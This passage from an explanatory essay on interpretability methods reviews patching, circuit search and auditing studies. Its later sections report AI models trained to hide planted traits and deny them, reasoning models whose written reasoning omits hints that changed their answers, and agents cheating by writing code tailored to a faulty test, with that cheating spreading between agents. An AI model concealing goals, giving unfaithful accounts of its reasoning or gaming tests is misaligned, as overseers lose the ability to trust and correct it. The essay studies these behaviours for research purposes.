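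Compensation is easier to deal with in a network than in an animal. A neuroscientist has to silence a region quickly, before the brain adjusts, but a researcher can freeze the later layers of a network at their original values and measure the direct effect. This measurement leaves out whatever the component normally contributes through later layers. McGrath and colleagues also note that compensation is usually partial, so ablation still gives some indication of which components matter. A small effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, and they expect more important components to be better protected.

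### Testing an algorithm with causal abstraction

Researchers use causal abstraction to test a guess about which variables a network uses. They write down a simple algorithm and check whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would. Suppose a network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs (a + b) × c, and a researcher thinks it first computes S = a + b and then multiplies S by c.

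To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 9, and on 4, 5 and 6, for which S is 4 + 5 = 9. In an interchange intervention, the researcher then repeats the first run but sets the part of the network that supposedly holds S to its value from the second run. If the guess is right, the network should output 9 × 3 = 27. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

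S may not be in any single neuron, so researchers often look for it with distributed alignment search. This method keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a linear change of coordinates until swapping some of the coordinates between inputs produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs of inputs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, mention accuracy of about 85% for Alpaca, a language model, on a simple reasoning task. They add that even 100% accuracy supports the algorithm only for the interventions tried.

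Whether researchers can match a network to an algorithm depends heavily on how flexible a change of coordinates they allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if every mapping is allowed.

The example above shows how this can happen. Suppose the network actually multiplies first, so that a middle layer holds a × c, b × c and c, and the last layer adds the two products. The middle layer holds 3, 6 and 3 in the first run and 24, 30 and 6 in the second. A flexible mapping can compute S from the second run as (24 + 30) / 6 = 9. It can then rewrite the first run's values as S = 3, a = 1 and c = 3, change S to 9, compute b as 9 − 1 = 8, and convert the result back to middle-layer values of 3, 24 and 3. The network adds 3 and 24 and outputs 27, as predicted. The test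 succeeds for every pair of inputs (as long as c isn't zero) because the mapping computes a + b, which the network never does.

A linear mapping can't produce the right answer here, because that answer multiplies a number from one run by a number from the other, and a linear swap followed by an addition produces only sums. Most researchers use linear mappings on the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions, so that hypothesis is one of the assumptions behind their results. Without it, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in a mapping in exchange for accuracy. Complex probes have the same problem.

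### Dormant pathways and the editing of facts

Even a linear method can find the wrong direction. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a three-unit network that copies its input. The network's output is 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with unit 3 patched from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
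| Input 1, with the combination of units 1 and 2 patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Only unit 3 normally carries the input to the output. Unit 1 changes with the input but affects nothing, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0. The last row shows a patch along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. Their sum is 5 for input 5 and 1 for input 1, so the patch adds 4, split evenly between the two units. This makes unit 2 equal 2, and the output becomes 5. From the output alone, this direction appears to carry the input as well as unit 3 does.

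Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search on GPT-2 small and found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although that layer contributes very little to the indirect-object circuit. They expect such directions in every MLP layer that lies between two communicating components, because these layers have many activations that vary with the prompt but don't affect the layer's output. By contrast, a direction they found in the residual stream held up in further tests of how the surrounding heads use it.

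Wu and colleagues, some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the term "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also criticise the test that Makelov and colleagues used, which compares patching a whole direction with patching only the part of it that can affect the output. When Wu and colleagues applied this test to unit 3, patching only that part gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly rule out the unit that does the copying. They also interpret the 0% to 4.2% interchange accuracy of the MLP directions in GPT-2 as a failure to find anything.

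Their criticism of the test is convincing, and the low scores make the GPT-2 example less striking. But the last row of the table is still a problem for anyone who wants to know how the network normally works, because no input makes unit 2 equal 2.

Dormant pathways may also explain why editing a model's weights can apparently change a fact that those weights don't store. Researchers had used patching to find where a model stores a fact, such as the city of a landmark, and had then edited the weights there to change it. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), many studies treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right place. The paper argues that such an edit doesn't show whether editing works better where the evidence of storage is stronger, or whether another place would have worked better still. As Makelov and colleagues summarise the results,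 a simple kind of edit works whether or not the weights contain the fact. They show that this kind of edit is roughly equivalent to patching a single direction, so it can succeed by activating a dormant pathway.

Patching may still have correctly identified where the model looks up the fact. The result shows only that a successful edit is poor evidence for the location. Makelov and colleagues also cite findings that edits to one fact often fail to carry over to facts that follow from it, as one would expect if an edit overrides an answer without changing the knowledge behind it.

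### Activations that no prompt produces

Grant and colleagues study the wider problem of patched activations that differ from any the network normally produces. They prove that patching individual units often enough will produce such activations unless the units vary independently within fixed limits. Suppose the natural activations of two units always lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). One prompt puts them at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Taking the first unit's value from the first prompt and the second unit's from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from (0, 0). Grant and colleagues also found unnatural activations when they used three popular methods: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search.

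Unnatural activations are not always harmful. In the table above, patching unit 3 produces the values 1, 0 and 5, which never occur naturally because units 1 and 3 are always equal. This is harmless because unit 1 has no effect on the output. Patching the combination of units 1 and 2 is harmful because the output changes only through a value that unit 2 never normally takes.

Grant and colleagues built a similar case for a network that sorts inputs into class A or class B. Their patch added the average difference between the classes' activations, and the network then classified both of its B inputs as A. For one input, the change came entirely from a unit that no natural input activates. A researcher who saw only the outputs would think the patch had made the network reach A in its normal way. In an extended version of the network, the same patch gave A in some contexts and a third class,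 C, in others. A patch that seems safe on the prompts tested could therefore change behaviour in other contexts, and nobody can test them all. Whether a patch is harmful also depends on what the researcher claims. Activating a dormant unit doesn't matter if the claim is only that a direction can change the output.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty while distributed alignment search is learning. The penalty grows with the distance between a patched activation and the average of natural activations that have the same values of the relevant variables. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty made patched activations more natural without reducing interchange accuracy. In small artificial networks, a version of the penalty also helped the learned directions work on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues stress that the penalty reduces the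 risk without removing it, since a smaller departure from natural activations can still activate a hidden pathway. They also have no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

Steering is especially prone to this problem because it often needs very large changes to have any effect. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that if the next layer cancels part of what a layer writes, a modest change may largely disappear. Steering therefore has the same limit as artificially stimulating neurons, since it shows what a direction can do but not necessarily what it normally does.

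### Circuits that change with the prompts

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand, but newer methods automate the search. Barez and colleagues describe one that patches each connection in turn and deletes it if the output changes by less than a set amount, and a much faster one that estimates the effects of all the connections at once. Both need a set of prompts to represent the behaviour, and the choice of prompts affects which circuit they find. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, cite work showing that just paraphrasing the prompts can change circuits markedly.

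Anani and colleagues reduce this instability by running a search method many times. Each run deletes a random selection of the examples, and the procedure counts how often each component appears in the resulting circuits. It keeps components that appear in, say, more than 95% of runs and leaves out the rest. They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, these decisions would stay the same after any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where:

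r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here τ is the required share of runs and p is the probability of deleting each example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, their main setting for images, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. On larger sets of examples, their guarantees covered up to 59 changes, but this required deleting about 99% of the examples in each run.

On the indirect-object task, the certified circuit in GPT-2 small got every answer right with 58% fewer connections than the ordinary method needed. In image classifiers, certified circuits were also more accurate. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, they scored 94%, ordinary circuits 60% and the whole network 7%. The circuits' large lead over the whole network may be misleading, because Anani and colleagues tested the circuit for each class, such as crocodiles, only on pictures of that class. A circuit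 that tended to answer "crocodile" for any picture would also score well.

The guarantee concerns stability, and a stable circuit can still be wrong. If nearly every crocodile photograph includes water, a component that responds to water may appear in the circuit in almost every run. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour. Their method also can't determine how many other circuits would explain the same behaviour equally well.

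### Stating the assumptions

A patching result supports a causal explanation only under certain assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching: the components found must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate dormant pathways, and the score must measure the behaviour the researcher cares about. They want interpretability papers to state such assumptions, as economists do when they estimate a causal effect, and to say how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

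An audit of 30 papers found none with a section on identification assumptions. Depending on how the auditors resolved disagreements, between 19 and 26 of the papers used a score, such as how much of the behaviour a circuit preserves, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify it.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is. The two people who classified the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal whether a paper had such a section. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions, with an agreement score of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An earlier audit of ten papers, though done by one person, is better evidence on whether papers have such a section because it also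 searched the main texts. None of the ten had a dedicated section, but six discussed their assumptions in part.

Researchers can also address the problem without giving it its own section. Wang and colleagues, whose paper is in the audit, tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the hardest test. That result is more informative than a list of untested assumptions.

A more basic objection is that this research is engineering, which succeeds if it lets people predict and control what models do. Lin and Liu reply that their rule applies only to papers that use causal language. But controlling a model also depends on causal claims. A developer who adds a direction to make a model refuse harmful requests more often is relying on a claim about the effect of that intervention. Experiments on prompts like those of real users can establish that effect without showing how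 the model normally refuses, even if the direction works through a dormant pathway.

This is enough for a narrow purpose, but less so as the model is used in contexts further from those tested, because a dormant pathway may behave differently there. It is also not enough to support a developer's claim to have removed an ability from a model. Because of compensation and redundancy, the model may still have the ability after an ablation that seemed to work on the prompts tested, so the developer would need evidence that no other pathway can supply it.

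## Testing the methods on systems already understood

Nobody fully understands how GPT-2 small finishes the sentence about Mary and John, so nobody can say exactly what the 26-head circuit leaves out. A more direct way to judge a method is to apply it to a system people already understand, such as a machine that engineers designed, and see whether the method finds the known answer.

### The radio

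In the satirical essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the cell biologist Lazebnik (2002) describes hypothetical experiments that biologists would use to study a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts.

The biologists know only that the box should play music. They buy many working copies, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire leads to a long metal object, which they name the Most Important Component. Then a student in another laboratory shows that the metal object isn't essential but a graphite part seems to be, and names the graphite part the Really Important Component. The laboratories argue until somebody finds a switch that determines which of the two parts the radio needs, which means both sets of experiments were right, each for one position of the switch.

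The biologists' catalogue would help them replace a single burnt-out part in a radio, but not repair one in which several adjustable parts had the wrong settings, because a badly tuned part has the same appearance and connections as a well-tuned one. An engineer could fix either fault, because a circuit diagram gives the value of each part, which lets her calculate what the whole radio should do. Lazebnik wanted biologists to describe cells in a similarly quantitative language.

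Kamoun (2017) replies in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?* that biologists can alter an organism by editing its genome, much as programmers alter software, without understanding the organism deeply. This is a fair point about control, but a successful edit need not explain how the system works, as with the edits to facts in language models.

In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), neuroscientists compare 25 working computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers. Activity in the processor and the disk controller is less strongly connected in the broken computers. The neuroscientists can use this difference to diagnose the same fault in other computers, but they still don't know how a computer works.

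### The microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a real version of the experiment on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect, and built a simulator accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

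Computer science students learn that such a chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder switches on an adder, a circuit made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description.

They began with lesions, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

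| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit such as an adder, which any program may use. A neuroscientist who concluded that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors" would therefore be mistaken, and the result probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game. The 1,565 weren't necessarily idle, because the test covered only the start of each game, and keeping a transistor on does no harm if it would have been on whenever it mattered. As with genes, the result depends on how the researcher disables the part.

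Jonas and Kording then drew tuning curves, which show how often each transistor switched on at each brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to a particular brightness, but none of the five examples they present has a direct role in setting brightness. They suspect that the curves reflect differences between stages of the game, which would make the stage a confounder.

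Next they averaged the activity in five regions of the chip, as a brain scan does, and used Granger causality to look for links between them. The analysis correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. In Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. The regions' activity also had rhythms much like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.

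Finally, they used dimensionality reduction, which describes the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of a few shared patterns. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared the patterns with 25 known signals in the chip. Some matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These matches were real, but they explain little about how the chip computes.

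The researchers even had a perfect wiring diagram of the chip. An algorithm sorted the transistors in one part of it into several types by their connections, and some types did correspond to jobs such as storing a value. But the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and the sorting revealed little about how the parts work together.

### Objections to the chip experiment

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented the work to neuroscientists, some admired it and others accused him of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison misleading because brains vary in how they respond to the same situation, have backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn. A chip runs any program on the same hardware, but Sejnowski says that in a brain the software is the hardware.

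Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, predictable and open to any experiment. This answers the points about variability, backup circuits and rewiring, but is less convincing for methods that may suit brains better than chips. For example, they concede that tuning curves are arguably more justified in brains because brain areas are more specialised, though they add that this specialisation may be an illusion.

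The games also made it hard to isolate what any part does, because starting one requires many operations at once. Suppose one program repeatedly adds two numbers, and another takes the same steps but copies a number instead of adding. The transistors that only the first program needs are good candidates for the adder. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, but they doubt that neuroscientists can find a task that uses only one of the brain's functions. Their result therefore counts more against lesion studies of complicated behaviour than against lesions in general.

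They also applied the methods without first forming a hypothesis about how the chip works. They accept that better theories would have helped, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that data and standard analyses don't produce a theory by themselves, but weak evidence against using the same methods to test an existing theory.

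In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes testing the methods on trained neural networks, which are as easy to record and manipulate as the chip but more like brains. Lindsay sees an advantage in not knowing beforehand how a trained network does its task. Researchers who know the answer may unknowingly steer a method towards it, and systems with tidy mechanisms may favour methods that can find only tidy mechanisms. Lindsay would instead use new experiments to check the explanation a method produces.

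### Many explanations of one small network

Lindsay's proposal works only if the experiments can separate a true explanation from a false one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria for judging explanations of neural networks can make this distinction. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network was small enough for a computer to search exhaustively for explanations.

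Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it. To test this approach, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network with everything else deleted. They found 85 perfect circuits, meaning circuits that always gave the right answer. They then looked for interpretations of each perfect circuit that assign every neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

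An invented network shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Its inputs are a and b, and its two middle neurons compute u = 2a + b and v = a + 2b. The output is 1 if u + v is 3, and 0 if u + v is 0 or 6.

| a | b | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose one researcher counts each neuron as "on" when its value is 2 or more. Then u is on when a is 1, v is on when b is 1, and the output is 1 when exactly one of u and v is on. Another researcher counts u as on at 1 or more and v as on only at 3. Then u is on when at least one input is 1, v is on when both are, and the output is 1 when u is on and v is off. Both interpretations fit every row, but they predict different outputs for some interventions. If somebody set u to 1 while a and b were both 0, the first researcher would predict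 an output of 0 and the second an output of 1.

Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for where the network carries it out. Méloux and colleagues chose two ways of computing XOR from simpler logical operations and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. A mapping between algorithm and neurons was perfect if its interchange accuracy was 100%, meaning that every swap of activations had the predicted effect. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. As in the other search, many incompatible explanations passed the test without error, so interventions did not produce a unique answer either.

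The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and they count a circuit with one harmless extra connection as a new circuit. They considered preferring the simplest explanation, but this did not narrow the candidates to one.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other logical operations and with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. As the networks grew, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation. The number of explanations fell significantly as networks had to learn more operations at once, up to four. The researchers had expected this, because a network that learns more operations has less spare capacity.

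Exhaustive searches are impossible in large networks, but Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Language models differ greatly from these networks. They learn a huge number of tasks, which might reduce the problem of multiple perfect circuits, but their size might make it worse. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why.

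One defence is that explanations don't have to be unique as long as they help people predict and control a system. Méloux and colleagues see Wu and colleagues' defence of distributed alignment search as partly this argument. They also point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying things but predict the same results.

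This defence works if the rival explanations agree on everything that anyone wants to predict. The two interpretations of the invented network agree on every input but differ on what would happen if somebody changed u. Whether the defence works also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Any of the 85 circuits will do for predicting the network's answers, but somebody who wants to stop it from computing XOR has to know about all of them, because removing one may leave another intact.

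### Networks with a planted algorithm

Researchers can also build a network around a known algorithm and test whether a method finds it. Tracr, a tool released in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. These weights differ from those of a trained network, so the InterpBench benchmark retrains the converted networks to have more natural weights while keeping each step of the program in the same component. The training also penalises any contribution from other components, which removes the backup routes that make ordinary networks hard to study.

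In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of these networks to test whether language models can explain circuits. One network takes a row of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". Its first component detects each "x", and a later one averages the results. The language model received the circuit and a few examples of the network's behaviour, and had to describe each component's role and the overall task. It examined the activations, proposed a role for a component, and tested the proposal by ablation or patching.

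Khan and colleagues also removed the observation step and the intervention step in turn. The table gives the share of tasks that each model described correctly.

| Model | Full procedure | Without observation | Without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 25% | 23% | 24% |

Both steps helped, but the models did nearly as well without interventions, partly because they could sometimes guess the task from the examples. When Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general programming agent, 31 of the networks and no set procedure, it intervened on only 15, only observed another 12, and never loaded the other 4. It still described as many tasks correctly as the full procedure did with the same model. A correct description of the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent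 has learned how the network performs it.

They also tried the procedure on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model, using ten components that earlier research had linked to adding three numbers. Some of these components seem important from their activations, but intervening on them has little effect. Claude described eight of the ten correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, which had described the most tasks correctly in the artificial networks, got only one right, because it often mistook activity that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten components is a small sample, but the results show that a high score on planted algorithms doesn't guarantee success on a natural network.

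The results of testing sparse autoencoders on artificial activations also depend on the details of what researchers plant. One design that Korznikov and colleagues tested found nearly all the planted directions when every direction was equally common, but far fewer when some were much more common than others, as in real text. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made artificial activations more realistic by including features that tend to occur together and features that are special cases of others. They found that one flexible design rebuilt the activations more accurately by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features.

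### Language models with a hidden trait

Other researchers train a language model to have a trait that it conceals, then see whether investigators can find it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward system. Human investigators can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

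In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 traits, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned their trait from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and all had further training not to confess it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its trait, succeeding if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

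| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's reply must follow | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

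In the three best tools, another language model wrote the varied inputs. When the investigator had to write them itself, it did no better than in ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered the text-continuation tool, the investigator never used it. Honesty steering made the investigator do worse because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and it followed these false leads.

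White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to investigate. They lowered it by about 4 points on models trained more strongly not to confess. The tools helped most by suggesting what to ask. In one set of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 using a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features suggested regulation as a topic, and the investigator confirmed the bias by asking about it. In another case, the features pointed to programming problems, but the investigator never guessed that the model was cheating on programming tests. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence.

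Prompting does well partly because many of these models reveal their trait in conversation. *Pando* (2026) calls this a confounder, because a white-box tool may seem to help when the investigator has only asked better questions. Its benchmark controls whether a model explains its planted rule truthfully, falsely or not at all. Prompting matched or beat every white-box method when the explanations were true. When they were missing or false, some white-box methods helped, especially those that use gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each part would change the output.

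Results also depend on how researchers plant the trait. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51% for models trained on documents and lightly trained against confessing, but 22% for models trained on conversations and more strongly trained against it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that differences between training methods were not consistent across traits, models or white-box methods. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that, in medical models with planted biases, three white-box methods all helped uncover racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find.

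These traits, like the behaviour planted in the sleeper agents, may be easier to detect than natural ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether success in these games carries over to behaviour that nobody planted.

A model may not clearly show the trait planted in it. Before using 13 of the smaller *AuditBench* models, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked that each one showed its documented trait in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model. Only seven passed. The paper's method found the trait in all seven. An investigator who reported no strong trait in one of the other six might have been right but still marked wrong.

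## Experiments on prompts and training data

Researchers can also run experiments on a model without looking inside it, by changing the prompt or the training data and comparing the outputs. This avoids the main obstacle to intervening inside the network, the need to identify which of its internal numbers represent a concept. The results show what a behaviour depends on, but not how the network produces it.

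### Paired prompts

The simplest experiment compares two prompts that differ in one respect. Suppose a chatbot sometimes refuses to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about stopping a program. A researcher sends the question 200 times, then another 200 times with "stop" in place of "kill". The researcher repeats each prompt because a model's output is usually partly random. If the model refuses 24 times with the first wording and never with the second, the word "kill" caused the refusals. No confounder can explain the difference, because the researcher chose the word and kept everything else the same.

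This result covers one word in one sentence, and a general claim about the word would need many such pairs. It is also hard to change only one thing. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave models questions along with clues about the user's preferences, such as political views. In one comparison, the same clue appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. The clue's text was identical, but the second version also had to include a tool call. In another, the clue was either a plain summary of the user's views or the raw emails and notes that revealed them. That changes the wording, the format and the amount of inference needed, so a difference in the answers can't be attributed to any one of these alone.

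### Does the stated reasoning mention the cause?

It is tempting to read the steps that a reasoning model writes out as an explanation of its answer. Paired prompts allow a test of this, because a researcher who plants a cause knows what the explanation should include. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option C.
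3. Count the hint as influential if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. In those cases, check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Young reports that in a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Tests like this measure what researchers call faithfulness, which is unrelated to the faithfulness condition for causal graphs.

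Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, most of them newer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that they had chosen the suggested answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%) and most likely to acknowledge one from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%).

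These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the language model judging the reasoning used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same answers a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than comparing rates between studies.

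Planting the hint is an intervention, so it can show that hints change answers on average. The inference in step 3, that the hint changed a particular answer, doesn't follow from the intervention alone. Suppose a model changes its answer 9% of the time when asked the same question twice without a hint, and its new answers are spread evenly over the three other options. It would then switch to the hinted answer on 3% of questions even if the hint did nothing, and its reasoning could accurately leave the hint out. Young used settings that remove most of this randomness.

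Step 4 only involves observing the text, so it can't show whether the answer depended on the written reasoning. Testing that requires editing the reasoning. Young cites a study in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can leave out a hint without misrepresenting how the model reached its answer, because a short text can't list everything that affected a large computation. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests. Their argument is a good defence of written reasoning as a partial explanation, but it is less reassuring to someone who reads the reasoning to catch one particular influence, because the reasoning can still leave that influence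 out.

Gema and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning records a decision to adapt the answer to the user's preference. In all 15 models they tested, the largest with 1.6 trillion weights, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when the clue to the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. The gap matters for AI agents because they get much of their information from tools.

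### Cheating among AI agents

Agents also read one another's work, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way. Vaid preregistered the 17 experiments, fixing their design and analysis in advance, and ran them with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming task with one wrong test, which a correct program always failed. The instructions told agents to report such a problem and forbade writing code tailored to the tests. An agent cheated if it wrote such code anyway, for example by making the program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

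When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In another experiment, agents worked in teams over three rounds and could read their teammates' submissions from the previous round, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents who saw a cheating submission labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These two figures don't prove that agents influenced each other, because nobody assigned agents to see a cheat. They saw one if a teammate had cheated, and teammates worked on the same problem. If six of the 17 problems tempted every agent to cheat and the other 11 tempted none, about 35% of agents would cheat in the first round, close to the 33% that Vaid observed. In later rounds, every agent with a cheating teammate would cheat and no other agent would, even if no agent ever looked at another's work.

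Vaid's later experiments rule this out. Vaid wrote the record of teammates' work, so the experimenter decided whether an agent saw a cheat. The agents being compared were copies of the same model working on the same set of problems, which makes the groups alike in the way that randomisation makes groups of patients alike. One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
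|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is large in all three models. For GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used in most of the experiments, it is smaller than the jump from 7% to 94%, because 44% cheated without seeing any cheat. A sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted probably explains most of this cheating. When agents working alone got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

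A teammate's cheat could spread because it shows that cheating is allowed or because it shows how to do it. Vaid separated these by keeping the cheat the same and changing the text around it. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, so permission matters. But 68% is still high, and in another experiment 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat they saw, probably because they had learned a method that worked.

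Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between teammates. Seeing honest agents fail may also have contributed to the cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none cheated when the record was empty. Vaid did assign which networks had honest agents that warned others about the faulty test. After three rounds, 12% of agents in those networks were cheating, compared with 30% in the networks without warnings.

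The habit carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

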